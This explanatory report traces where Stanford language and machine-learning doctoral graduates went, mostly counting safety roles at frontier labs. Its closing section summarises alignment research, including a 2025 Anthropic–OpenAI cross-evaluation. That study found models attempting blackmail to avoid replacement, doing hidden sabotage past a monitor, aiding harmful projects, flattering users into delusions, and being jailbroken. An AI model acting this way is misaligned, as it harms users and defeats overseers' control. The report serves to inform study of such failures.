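# Where Stanford's language and machine learning doctorates went: alignment, interpretability and evaluation roles at frontier AI labs

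## Which graduates and which jobs are meant?

Stanford University trains many of the researchers who build and study large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its doctoral graduates in this field go to universities, start-ups, investment firms and large technology companies. Some join the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence group and xAI. Some technical staff at these labs work to make models more capable or useful, while others study whether the models behave as intended and what harm they could do. The share of Stanford graduates in each group depends a good deal on who counts as a Stanford graduate and what counts as safety work, because the numbers are small and many job titles don't show which kind of work a person does.

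### The Stanford groups

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study of how computers can process, produce and understand human language. Christopher Manning started Stanford's NLP group in 2000, according to the group's own history. Dan Jurafsky joined in 2004 and Percy Liang in 2012, and by 2025 the core faculty also included Christopher Potts, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Monica Lam, Diyi Yang and Yejin Choi. The group had fewer than ten members in its earliest years, was in the teens until about 2010, and now has more than 100. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so many of those who joined as the group grew have not yet reached the job market.

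The Stanford NLP Group worked on grammar and parsing in its early years and took up neural networks from about 2010. Since 2021, according to the group's account of its research, it has worked mostly on foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers then adapt to many tasks. This work includes benchmarks for comparing models, ways of turning a raw model into an assistant, and model safety. A student could therefore leave with skills that a lab would want in several different departments.

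Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which Liang directs, is part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its students take their doctorates in ordinary departments. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was CRFM's Society Lead while Liang and Jurafsky advised his doctorate in computer science, according to his PyTorch Conference biography. Counting CRFM graduates separately from NLP graduates would therefore mostly count the same people twice.

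The statistical and machine learning side is looser. The Stanford Machine Learning Group describes itself as a blend of people from AI, systems, theory and statistics, and in practice each professor runs a separate lab. Six of them matter here:

- John Duchi, whose doctoral students take degrees in statistics, electrical engineering and computer science.
- Tengyu Ma, who has taught the university's course on machine learning theory.
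- Chelsea Finn, whose areas in Stanford AI Lab's *FY23 New AI research areas Fall 2022* (2022) are robotics, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and empirical machine learning.
- Stefano Ermon, who works on probabilistic models of data, the subject at the centre of Stanford HAI's *Stefano Ermon* profile.
- Chris Ré, whose group, Hazy Research, builds machine learning systems and studies how models can learn from weak or noisy labels.
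- Noah Goodman, who holds posts in psychology and computer science and also appears among the NLP Group's faculty.

Professors in these groups often share students, and some people belong to more than one group. Hashimoto was a postdoctoral researcher with both Duchi and Liang, according to the research funder Schmidt Sciences, before he became a professor in both the statistical machine learning and NLP groups. Rohith Kuditipudi is a current doctoral student of Duchi's, with Liang as co-adviser, and the NLP Group also lists him. Sang Michael Xie wrote his dissertation under Liang, with Ma as co-adviser, according to Stanford University's *Tengyu Ma* profile. *Lab Members*, the roster of Finn's IRIS Lab, lists Eric Mitchell as a former doctoral student, and so does the NLP Group's roster. Adding up the rosters would count Mitchell twice, so this report counts each person once, regardless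 of how many advisers they had.

### How a lab divides its technical work

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, staff run the network over a vast body of text and adjust the numbers until it predicts the next word or fragment well. Much of the work concerns the text itself. A researcher might compare two rules for discarding low-quality web pages by training a small model on the pages each rule keeps and testing both models. Academics can work on this too. Tristan Thrush, a doctoral student under Hashimoto and Potts, works on ways to improve pretraining data, according to Stanford Data Science's *Tristan Thrush* profile.

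After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. In preference training, a common part of this work, people or another AI system judge which of two answers is better, and researchers train the model to produce answers like the better one. Other work rewards the model for solving problems that a computer can check, such as programming exercises. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-led its post-training team from 2022 to 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman* profile, that team developed the models for ChatGPT and for the interface that outside programmers use to access OpenAI's systems. Product teams then build the service around the model. An engineer on such a team might reduce the delay before an answer appears or connect the assistant to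 a user's calendar.

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and how to tell when it does not. They might place a model in a simulated office where it could finish its assignment by deceiving a colleague, count how often it does so, change the training, and count again. Anthropic's *Research* includes work on reducing "agentic misalignment", harmful conduct by a model acting as an agent. One of Schulman's stated interests is scalable oversight, the alignment problem of how people can supervise a model whose work is too long or too difficult to check line by line.

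Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model. They might search for a pattern that appears whenever the model handles a particular idea, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern helps produce the answer rather than merely being correlated with it.

Staff who evaluate dangerous capabilities test what a model could do if people misused it or it acted without supervision. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In a typical cybersecurity test, staff give the model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it breaks in. General evaluation uses similar methods for a different purpose, such as checking whether a new model scores better than the last one on mathematics or summarisation.

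Societal-impacts researchers study the people who use the models. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users told the company what they want from AI and what they fear about it. In another, researchers analysed millions of interactions between people and AI agents to find out how much autonomy people give the agents and whether the agents' actions are risky.

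Companies do not organize their teams exactly along these lines. Anthropic has combined its Frontier Red Team, its Societal Impacts team and its economists in the Anthropic Institute, so a graduate whose page lists only "Anthropic Institute" as an employer could be testing models for hacking skill or tracking their effect on wages. People also move between these types of work. Schulman worked on post-training at OpenAI, then on aligning language models at Anthropic.

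### Three definitions of a safety role

No single definition of "safety" would satisfy everyone in the field, so it makes sense to count under three definitions and see how much the result changes.

Under the narrow definition, a job is a safety role if the person's own page, the employer or a roster names an alignment, interpretability or safety-evaluation team. A person's plain statement that they work on AI safety at the lab also counts. Jesse Mu qualifies because the Stanford NLP Group's *People* entry for him reads "Alignment Team, Anthropic". Few would dispute the jobs this definition includes, but it misses people who do safety work and do not advertise their team.

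The middle definition adds societal-impacts research, which measures effects on people and often covers risk, though much of it concerns ordinary use. It also adds anyone who is first author of a safety paper written at the lab. Lab papers can list dozens of names, and in this field the first author usually did the most work. A single paper is still weaker evidence than a team name, since a researcher may write one safety paper and spend the rest of the year on something else.

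The broad definition adds preference training and general evaluation. Both can serve safety, because preference training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and a general benchmark can expose unreliable answers. But both also improve products, and researchers disagree about whether preference training is alignment work at all. The broad count is therefore an upper estimate, and it probably includes some people who wouldn't describe their jobs as safety work.

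| Work at the lab | Strictest definition that includes it |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Narrow |
| Interpretability | Narrow |
| Dangerous-capability and other safety evaluation | Narrow |
| Societal-impacts research | Middle |
| Any technical job, if the person is first author of a safety paper written at the lab | Middle |
| Preference training | Broad |
| General evaluation | Broad |
| Pretraining, other post-training, product | None |

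### What counts as evidence of a job

This report counts a job only if the graduate, the employer or an adviser has published it, and gives the date as of which the information was current. A graduate's research topic is not enough to classify their job, because someone who wrote a thesis on interpretability and now works at OpenAI may be doing interpretability there or training the next model.

The rule leaves many people unassigned. The NLP Group's roster as of 21 September 2025 lists Alex Tamkin as "Research Scientist, Anthropic", Rohan Taori under "Anthropic", and Ananya Kumar and Eric Mitchell under "OpenAI". None of these entries names a team, so each person's team stays unknown unless other published evidence identifies it. Even a senior title can leave the team unclear. Yang Song, who took his doctorate under Ermon, gives his position in *Yang Song* as Research Principal at Meta Superintelligence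 Labs, where he co-leads research overall, but he names no safety team.

There is reason to expect more capabilities staff than safety staff among the blanks, though not every blank should be read as capabilities work. The five teams on Anthropic's research page cover alignment, economics, red-teaming, interpretability and societal impacts, and none covers pretraining, post-training or product. Safety researchers there therefore have a public team name to put on a web page, while many of their colleagues may not.

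Where two pages disagree, this report uses the more recent one, because people in this field change employers quickly and university rosters lag behind. The 2025 roster puts Sang Michael Xie at Meta. A year later, in *Sang Michael Xie*, he describes himself as a researcher at OpenAI working on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, after a period on Meta's Llama models. The roster lists Sam Bowman as an associate professor at New York University, but on Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page he says he works on "technical AI safety at Anthropic" and is on long-term leave from the university. Relying on the roster alone would leave him out of the labs, and so out of the safety count.

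Rosters are also late in recording graduation. The NLP Group still listed Omar Khattab as a current member in September 2025, although *Christopher Potts +> Group* dates Khattab's doctorate to 2024. Advisers' lists help to identify such cases.

The employer's name can need checking as much as the team does. The NLP Group's roster lists Urvashi Khandelwal at "Google Research", while Jurafsky's list of former students, on Stanford University's *dan's lab (and see the stanford nlp group)*, gives Google DeepMind. Of the two, only Google DeepMind is a frontier lab in the sense used here. An entry that gives only "Meta" is also ambiguous, because the company employs many AI researchers outside its superintelligence group. Such entries are best shown as unresolved.

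Some well-known AI companies are not among the five labs. Duchi's *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers* lists Daniel Levy as a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Finn's former student Rafael Rafailov works at Thinking Machines. Both companies do advanced AI research, but this report counts both graduates among those who went elsewhere.

### Why completed doctorates stand apart

The main count covers only people who completed a Stanford PhD under an adviser in these groups. It excludes many others at the labs who have ties to Stanford, including former postdocs. Esin Durmus, whom the NLP Group's roster lists on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, was a postdoc at Stanford under Jurafsky and Hashimoto from 2020 to 2022. Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras, whom the same roster lists at OpenAI, were also Stanford postdocs, as was Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, a co-founder of xAI.

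These postdocs already had doctorates when they came to Stanford, so they had their first long training in research, and often chose their subject, before that. A doctoral student spends years under one or two advisers and usually forms a research direction there, so the doctorate is a better place to look for the influence of a group's culture. Including the postdocs would also change the result noticeably, because a few extra people can change a share when the total is small. Durmus alone would add one person to the count under the middle definition.

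Master's students and undergraduates have a shorter and more varied connection to Stanford, and some move from a lab back to university. Finn's roster includes Nathan Hu, an undergraduate member who worked at Anthropic and then returned to Stanford for a doctorate. People who left a PhD without finishing are a separate group. Their choices are of interest because a lab may have hired them away for skills that were in demand, but they did not complete the training under study.

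The definition also excludes people whom Stanford professors advised but who earned their doctorates elsewhere, because counting them would credit Stanford with other universities' work. Jurafsky's list includes doctorates from the University of Colorado Boulder, several of them from before he came to Stanford, and Potts's includes three from the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

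## Where did the graduates go?

More of these groups' doctoral graduates are known to work at universities than at the frontier labs. Six public lists name 129 different graduates, and 104 of them have a known employer. Thirty work at universities or research institutes, and 17 work at one of the five labs. Another 18 work at Google or Meta, but their public entries don't identify their units, so the number at the labs could be as high as 35. The remaining 39 work at start-ups, other companies and investment firms.

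The lists contradict each other on several people, including some who matter for the lab count.

### The NLP Group's roster

The longest list is the Stanford NLP Group's roster. On 21 September 2025 it had 78 people under its heading for former PhD students.

| Employer on the roster | People |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 23 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 16 |
| Other established technology companies | 11 |
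| Start-ups | 9 |
| Meta | 5 |
| Investment firms | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| No employer given | 5 |
| Total | 78 |

Each person appears in one row, and anyone with two jobs is listed under what appears to be the main one. John Hewitt was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind and had an assistant professorship at Columbia University starting in 2025, so he is among the 23. Will Hamilton is an adjunct professor at McGill University and a senior researcher at the investment firm Citadel, so he is in the investment row.

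Two of the 78, Huihsin Tseng and Jason Brenier, took their doctorates at the University of Colorado Boulder. Tseng works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Brenier is an investor. Without them, the roster lists 76 people from Stanford. It gives no graduation years, and its heading doesn't show whether everyone listed finished the degree, so the count may include a few people who left early.

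Five of the 78 doctoral graduates work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The roster lists about half as many former postdocs, four of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Far more of the doctoral graduates work at universities than at OpenAI and Anthropic. Danqi Chen and Peter Henderson are at Princeton, Jacob Steinhardt is at Berkeley and Robin Jia is at the University of Southern California. Others run companies, among them Richard Socher at You.com and Spence Green at Lilt.

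Google employs more of the graduates than any other company, but most of the 16 entries don't show whether the person works at Google DeepMind. Only Drew Arad Hudson and Abi See appear under "DeepMind". Jurafsky's list of former students, Stanford University's *dan's lab*, places two more there, Urvashi Khandelwal and Yun-Hsuan Sung, who is a research director. The other 12 entries read "Google", "Google Research", "Google AI" or, for Thang Luong, "Google Brain". Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, so Luong may well belong in the lab count, but his entry is weak evidence of where he works now because it still uses the old name.

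Meta's five entries have the same problem. One lists "Facebook", one lists Facebook AI Research, one lists a responsible-AI team, and two list only Meta. None mentions the superintelligence group.

### Errors in the roster entries

Sam Bowman belongs in the Anthropic count, although the roster lists him only as a professor. According to his New York University page, he went on research leave in summer 2022 and has spent most of that time leading a research group at Anthropic. The Foresight Institute's copy of his biography still listed him there in September 2026. Potts, his former supervisor, introduced him in *Podcast episode* as a professor on sabbatical at Anthropic. The roster had therefore been out of date for about three years.

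The NLP Group lists Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, but Stanford CoCoLab, Goodman's research group, lists him as an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. The other evidence favours Anthropic. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) described him as an Anthropic researcher on a May 2025 event page. *Alex Tamkin*, a profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the same employer, as does a December 2025 copy of his homepage. CoCoLab's list is also out of date for Robert Hawkins. In May 2026 it still placed him at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, although the NLP Group had listed him among its Stanford faculty by September 2025. The San Diego entry could refer to a job that Tamkin once planned to take, but none of the other profiles mentions it.

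Ananya Kumar's entry was correct at the time of the September 2025 copy but soon became outdated. The Org's *Ananya Kumar*, a page on a site that compiles company staff lists, lists him at OpenAI from July 2023 to October 2025. He then became a research lead at TBD Labs, part of Meta's superintelligence group. Sang Michael Xie moved from Meta to OpenAI, so the number of roster graduates at OpenAI remains two.

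Three other entries conflict with Jurafsky's more recent list, and in each case the newer entry is the better guide:

- Dan Iter is at Microsoft on the roster and at the start-up Fastino on Jurafsky's list.
- Eva Portelance has moved from a postdoc at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to a professorship at HEC Montréal.
- The roster's entry for a postdoc at MIT is, judging by its alphabetical place, Ignacio Cases, whom Jurafsky lists at the start-up Orby AI.

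With these corrections, 11 of the 76 Stanford graduates work at a frontier lab. Four are at Anthropic (Bowman, Jesse Mu, Rohan Taori and Tamkin), four at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Meta's superintelligence group. Sixteen more are at Google or Meta, but it is unclear in which unit.

The roster also lists many of the newest graduates as current students. Manning, Jurafsky and Potts have between them 11 students who finished in 2024 or 2025. In September 2025 the roster listed five of them as former students and six as current students: Omar Khattab, Ria Kalluri, Shikhar Murty, Anna Goldie, Rishi Bommasani and Kaitlyn Zhou. Anyone who used only the roster's list of former students to check whether recent graduates were joining the labs would miss these six.

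### The advisers' own lists

Several advisers publish lists of their former students. Jurafsky, Finn and Duchi include the students' jobs. Manning's *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students’ Dissertations* gives 33 Stanford dissertations with their dates, and Potts's *Group* lists 16 Stanford doctorates for which he was the primary adviser, but neither gives employers. For their students, the employers in the table below come from matching names to the other lists and to personal pages.

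| List | Date | Graduates | Universities | Frontier labs | Google or Meta, unit unclear | Other employers | Employer not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Group, corrected | Sept 2025 | 76 | 21 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 5 |
| Manning | Last entry June 2025 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Jurafsky | April 2026 | 31 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Potts | Sept 2026 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Finn | June 2026 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
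| Duchi | May 2026 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| All six, each person once | | 129 | 30 | 17 | 18 | 39 | 25 |

The six lists have 184 entries, including 55 repeats. Most of the overlap is between the NLP Group's roster and its own professors' lists. For instance, the roster includes 27 of Manning's 33 students. Two of the lab employees, Bowman and Eric Mitchell, are on three lists each. Manning and Potts supervised Bowman together, and Mitchell is on Manning's list, Finn's list and the roster.

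The graduates' employers vary a great deal by adviser. Of the 27 Jurafsky students with a known employer, 14 work at universities or research institutes. None of the 27 is at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the one person on his list at Anthropic, Esin Durmus, was a postdoc. Many of his students took their doctorates in linguistics, which may help explain why so many are professors. Michael Hahn teaches at Saarland University, Rob Voigt at Northwestern University and Uriel Cohen Priva at Brown University.

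By contrast, none of the 14 former PhD students listed by Finn's group, the IRIS Lab, works at a university. Annie Xie, Allan Zhou and Archit Sharma are at Google DeepMind, Mitchell is at OpenAI, and Tianhe Yu is listed only as being at "Google". Several others work for companies that build robots or self-driving cars, including Suraj Nair at the Toyota Research Institute, Kaylee Burns at Waymo and Kyle Hsu at Tesla. Finn works on robot learning, so such companies are a natural place for her students to look for jobs. Two more founded start-ups that the roster doesn't name.

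Duchi's 14 students are more evenly spread. Yu Bai is at OpenAI, Annie Marsden is at Google DeepMind, and Karan Chadha works at Meta, though his unit isn't given. Daniel Levy co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Yair Carmon divides his time between that company and Tel Aviv University. Others work at Apple, Amazon, Waymo and the investment firm Two Sigma. Counting Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines as frontier labs would add Levy and Rafael Rafailov, a former student of Finn's, raising the combined total from 17 to 19, or to 20 with Carmon.

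Among the NLP Group's founders and early professors who give dates for every student, Manning has the list that goes back furthest, and many of his students finished before the present labs existed. Nine of them are at Google or Meta in unclear units, more than for any other adviser. Another seven have no known employer. One of these is Dan Klein, who finished in 2005 and later advised Liang's doctorate, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Percy Liang* page. Klein evidently had an academic career, so we can't assume that students without a known employer work at labs.

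The same page lists only two doctoral students for Liang, Steinhardt in 2018 and Daniel Selsam in 2019, which shows how incomplete a general database can be for a busy adviser. It omits Xie's dissertation under Liang, and the NLP roster omits Selsam. Liang's other students enter the count mostly through that roster, so his share of the total is harder to establish than Manning's or Jurafsky's.

Only five of Potts's 16 students appear among the NLP Group's former students, and most of the others are linguists whose employers are unknown. His row is therefore weak evidence of how common each destination is. Zhengxuan Wu, who finished in 2026 and is at Google DeepMind, adds one person to the lab count.

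The combined total excludes the lists from Goodman's and Ré's groups because neither clearly separates Stanford doctorates from other connections. Goodman's list has 13 people described as graduate students, some of them also as postdocs, and gives no years. It places only Mu at a frontier lab. It gives no employer for Long Ouyang, and several other entries are out of date, including the one for Hawkins.

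Hazy Research, Ré's group, published news of 31 former members in December 2024. Start-ups dominate the list. Five people worked at Cartesia, an AI company that several of them had founded, and others held senior posts at Snorkel AI and Together AI. Many were professors, some of whom also worked at a company. Khaled Saab, a graduate of the group, and Kush Bhatia, a former postdoc in it, had joined Google DeepMind, and Braden Hancock was a director of AI at Meta. Nobody on the list was at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the group wrote the list to celebrate its alumni and invited others to ask to be added, so people with prominent jobs are probably overrepresented.

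Saab and Yang Song, a former student of Ermon's who is at Meta Superintelligence Labs, are not on any of the six combined lists. Counting them brings the number of doctoral graduates with evidence of a frontier-lab job to 19. All 19 are useful for looking at what individuals do. But the evidence for Saab is nearly two years old, and there is no comparable list of Ré's and Ermon's other advisees, so 17 of 104 is the better basis for estimating the share of graduates at frontier labs.

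### Whether the move to the labs is recent

Manning, Jurafsky, Potts and Duchi give graduation years for 91 different people. Grouping these people into three periods by graduation year gives a rough test of whether newer graduates are more likely to be at the labs.

| Year of doctorate | Graduates | Employer known | Frontier labs | Google or Meta, unit unclear | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
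| Up to 2020 | 55 | 40 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Among graduates with a known employer, the share confirmed to be at a lab rises from 8% in the oldest group (up to 2020) to 11% in the middle group and 27% in the newest (2024 onwards). The 27% is three of 11 people, which is a very small sample to draw conclusions from. If the oldest and newest groups were equally likely to be at a lab, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

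The unclear entries weaken the trend further. If all the Google and Meta staff in the table worked at Google DeepMind or in Meta's superintelligence group, the shares would be 28%, 22% and 36%, with no steady rise. Many of the older graduates joined Google when its research groups had other names, and public lists do not show which of them now work at Google DeepMind.

Universities employ about a third of the graduates in each of the two earlier groups and six of the 11 in the newest. But four of those six were Jurafsky's students, and his students also went into academia more often than other advisers' students in earlier years. With a different mix of advisers, the newest group's share could have been smaller than the earlier groups'.

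Half of the lab employees are missing from this table because the four dated lists don't include them. They are Mu, Taori, Tamkin, Kumar, Hudson, Sang Michael Xie and Finn's three students at Google DeepMind. Most of them probably finished their doctorates after 2020, and The Org dates Kumar's to June 2023. But adding only these nine would be misleading, since their fellow students who became professors or founded companies are also undated. Measuring the trend properly would require the graduation year of every student Liang, Finn and Goodman advised.

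Graduates can also move to a frontier lab years after finishing their doctorates. Stanford NLP Group's *In Their Own Words* (2016) records what that year's five PhD graduates did first. Gabor Angeli co-founded a start-up, Bowman became an assistant professor, Angel Chang took a part-time research job before a postdoc at Princeton, Luong joined Google Brain and Natalia Silveira joined Apple. OpenAI was then about half a year old and Anthropic did not exist. Bowman joined Anthropic after six years as a professor, whereas Kumar started at OpenAI the month after his time as a PhD student ended.

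There is good evidence that graduates' moves to OpenAI and Anthropic are recent, at least in the sense that both companies are young and the known starting dates fall in 2022 or later. There is much weaker evidence that each new group of graduates is more drawn to labs than the last.

### The 2025 and 2026 graduates

The four dated lists include nine people who finished in 2025 or 2026, and the employers of six are known.

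| Graduate | Doctorate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Bommasani | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Kaitlyn Zhou | 2025 | Cornell University (incoming) |
| Chen Cheng | 2025 | University of Chicago |
| Karan Chadha | 2025 | Meta, unit unclear |
| Annie Marsden | 2025 | Google DeepMind |
| Zhengxuan Wu | 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| Shikhar Murty | 2025 | Not known |
| Anna Goldie | 2025 | Not known |
| Gary Cheng | 2025 | Not known |

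Zhou and Chen Cheng both chose academia, but a count based on job titles would change as they took up their posts. In April 2026 Jurafsky's list still had Zhou as an incoming assistant professor. Duchi's list has Cheng as a postdoc, then a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

Wu says on his homepage that he now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. A reader who checked only the NLP Group's lists and Manning's dissertation list would have missed this. In September 2025 the NLP Group listed Wu both as a former master's student, with "PhD Student, Stanford" as his next step, and as a current doctoral student. Manning co-chaired Wu's doctorate, but Manning's dissertation list ends before Wu finished.

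Murty and Goldie could noticeably change the share of recent graduates at frontier labs. Both finished in June 2025 with dissertations on language models, Murty's on learning from interaction and Goldie's partly on reinforcement learning. The labs hire for both subjects, but a dissertation topic is not evidence of where a graduate went. Among those who finished in 2024 or later, the lab share would rise from three of 11 to five of 13 if both were at frontier labs, and fall to three of 13 if neither were.

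### Rankings of universities by lab hiring

Electronic Specifier's *Location rather than prestige driving big tech hiring* reports a ranking of universities by Resume Genius, a résumé software company. Using LinkedIn profiles, the company estimated that 3.12% of Stanford alumni had worked at Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Google or OpenAI, compared with 6.88% of Carnegie Mellon alumni. It also found that a large share of the alumni at OpenAI and Anthropic came from a small group of universities, including Stanford.

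*OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) ranks Stanford and the University of California as OpenAI's top sources of staff, based on figures from the data company Harmonic.

These rankings don't show where Stanford's doctoral graduates went. Resume Genius calculates its percentages from all of a university's alumni, so Stanford's lawyers, doctors and historians lower its figure. It also counts people who have since left the companies. Totals such as OpenAI's depend on a university's size as well as on how heavily the company recruits there.

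Neither ranking separates graduates by degree or type of job. A Stanford economics graduate who sells software at OpenAI counts the same as a doctoral graduate who trains its models. Sheryl Hsu, a former master's student in Finn's group who is at OpenAI, would count in either ranking but not in the doctoral total here. Stanford could therefore rank first even if few of its NLP doctorates joined the labs, and a high rank would not show whether those who did join worked on safety.

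## Who went into alignment research, and what have they done there?

Two of the doctoral graduates at frontier labs, Sam Bowman and Jesse Mu of Anthropic, clearly work on alignment now. Yining Chen worked on it at OpenAI in 2023, but Chen's current team is unknown. The table also includes three people who are easy to count by mistake, and it leaves out interpretability.

| Person | Stanford doctorate | Advisers | Alignment work at a lab | Current safety role? |
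|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | 2016 | Potts and Manning | Anthropic, since 2022 | Yes |
| Jesse Mu | 2023 | Goodman | Anthropic, on the alignment team in September 2025 | Yes |
| Yining Chen | 2023 | Ma | OpenAI, 2023 paper | Team unknown |
| Manas Joglekar | 2016 | Not established | OpenAI, two papers | Outside the count |
| Megha Srivastava | Unfinished in August 2026 | Sadigh and Boneh | Anthropic, as a contractor | Outside the count |
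| Jacob Steinhardt | 2018 | Liang | None now | Works outside the labs |

Chen is not on any of the six lists used to count 17 lab employees among 104 graduates, so that count does not change. Including Chen raises the wider total of doctoral graduates with evidence of a lab job from 19 to 20.

### Sam Bowman's route to Anthropic

Bowman finished his doctorate in linguistics in July 2016 with a thesis that Manning lists as *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*. In it, he studied whether a neural network can learn from examples to represent what a sentence means. One way to test this is to have the network classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music" and contradicts "The stage is empty". Bowman, Gabor Angeli, Potts and Manning built a collection of about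 570,000 such pairs, which other researchers widely used to train and compare models.

As a professor at New York University, he helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tests for comparing models. Models beat the human score on each within about two years. He moved to Anthropic in 2022 while on leave from the university. The Foresight Institute says he led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024, so for a time he worked on alignment in both places.

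A March 2026 profile from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, describes Sam Bowman as leader of an Anthropic group on alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation. Welfare here means whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. The profile also lists "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it) and "control" (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to evade its supervisors).

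Bowman took up alignment at New York University, and joined Anthropic six years after his doctorate. His career is therefore weak evidence that Stanford steered students towards the subject, though it fits the idea that Stanford trained people in measurement who later applied it to safety.

### The 2022 experiment on scalable oversight

Scalable oversight was hard to study in 2022 because no model was better than people at most tasks, so people could still check most of a model's work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed and called "sandwiching".

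The experimenters choose a task on which the model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts, who stand in for future supervisors of very capable models, try to get correct answers with the model's help and without asking an expert. The experimenters then check whether the supervision worked by comparing these answers with ones that experts have established.

Bowman's team used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. QuALITY has questions about long stories, and participants had only five minutes for each, too little to read the story properly. On both tests, participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. They could ask it to explain an answer and challenge the explanation before deciding for themselves.

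People with the assistant scored substantially higher than people alone or the assistant alone, though still below experts' estimated scores. Copying the assistant's answers would have given participants the same score as the assistant, so they must have rejected enough of its wrong answers to beat that score.

The experiment had two important limits. The model wasn't trying to mislead anyone, whereas oversight matters most when a model might. The team also didn't train the model on the participants' improved answers, which is what oversight would be for in practice. They called chatting with the model a trivial baseline, meaning a simple method that better ones should beat.

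One candidate for a better method was debate, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Bowman's group at New York University had tried short written debates in 2022 and found they did not help people answer hard reading questions. Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for which Julian Michael and colleagues, including Bowman, asked people who had read a story to debate in front of judges who had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

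Akbir Khan and colleagues, again including Bowman, then used language models as the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for a simple baseline. In both studies, the debaters could read and quote from a text that the judge lacked. It is less clear that debate would help when the debaters reason better than the judge, who may be unable to check a long argument as they would a quotation.

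The 2022 experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Current models roughly match the estimated expert score on MMLU, so a non-expert can no longer add much on that test.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Labs normally test their own models and choose what to publish, so the exercise gave outsiders a rare chance to see one lab's models tested by another. Bowman was first author of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

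Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI relaxed some of the outer safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic's team used three methods:

- An AI agent acted as an investigator. It invented situations, held many long conversations with the model under test, and looked for behaviour such as flattery or help with crime.
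- Researchers wrote scenarios by hand in which a model working for a fictional company could protect itself from replacement by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive.
- In sabotage tests, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a monitoring system noticing. These tests measure ability more than inclination, because the researchers tell the model to do the harmful task.

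No model did well on everything. The reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful projects, including synthesizing drugs and planning terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users to the point of supporting delusional beliefs, and all of them attempted blackmail at least occasionally in the hand-written scenarios. The Claude models completed more of the hidden sabotage tasks, partly because they were better at using software tools in that setting.

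In its half of the exercise, OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to draw out false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more factual errors.

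The results are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for judging which company's models were safer. Anthropic had developed its tests on Claude, knew how to set Claude up well, and used a Claude-based investigator. The situations were also artificial, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the two companies published in August 2025, so the findings would soon be out of date.

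### Megha Srivastava's place in the count

Megha Srivastava, the second author of Anthropic's report, is not in the main count. She took her bachelor's and master's degrees at Stanford, with Liang and Hashimoto as her master's advisers, and describes her work at Anthropic as a contractor's role supporting research projects and writing. Stanford University's *Megha Srivastava* still listed her in August 2026 as a PhD student, admitted in 2020. Finishing her doctorate would not bring her into the main count, because her doctoral advisers, Dorsa Sadigh and Dan Boneh, do not run any of the groups studied here.

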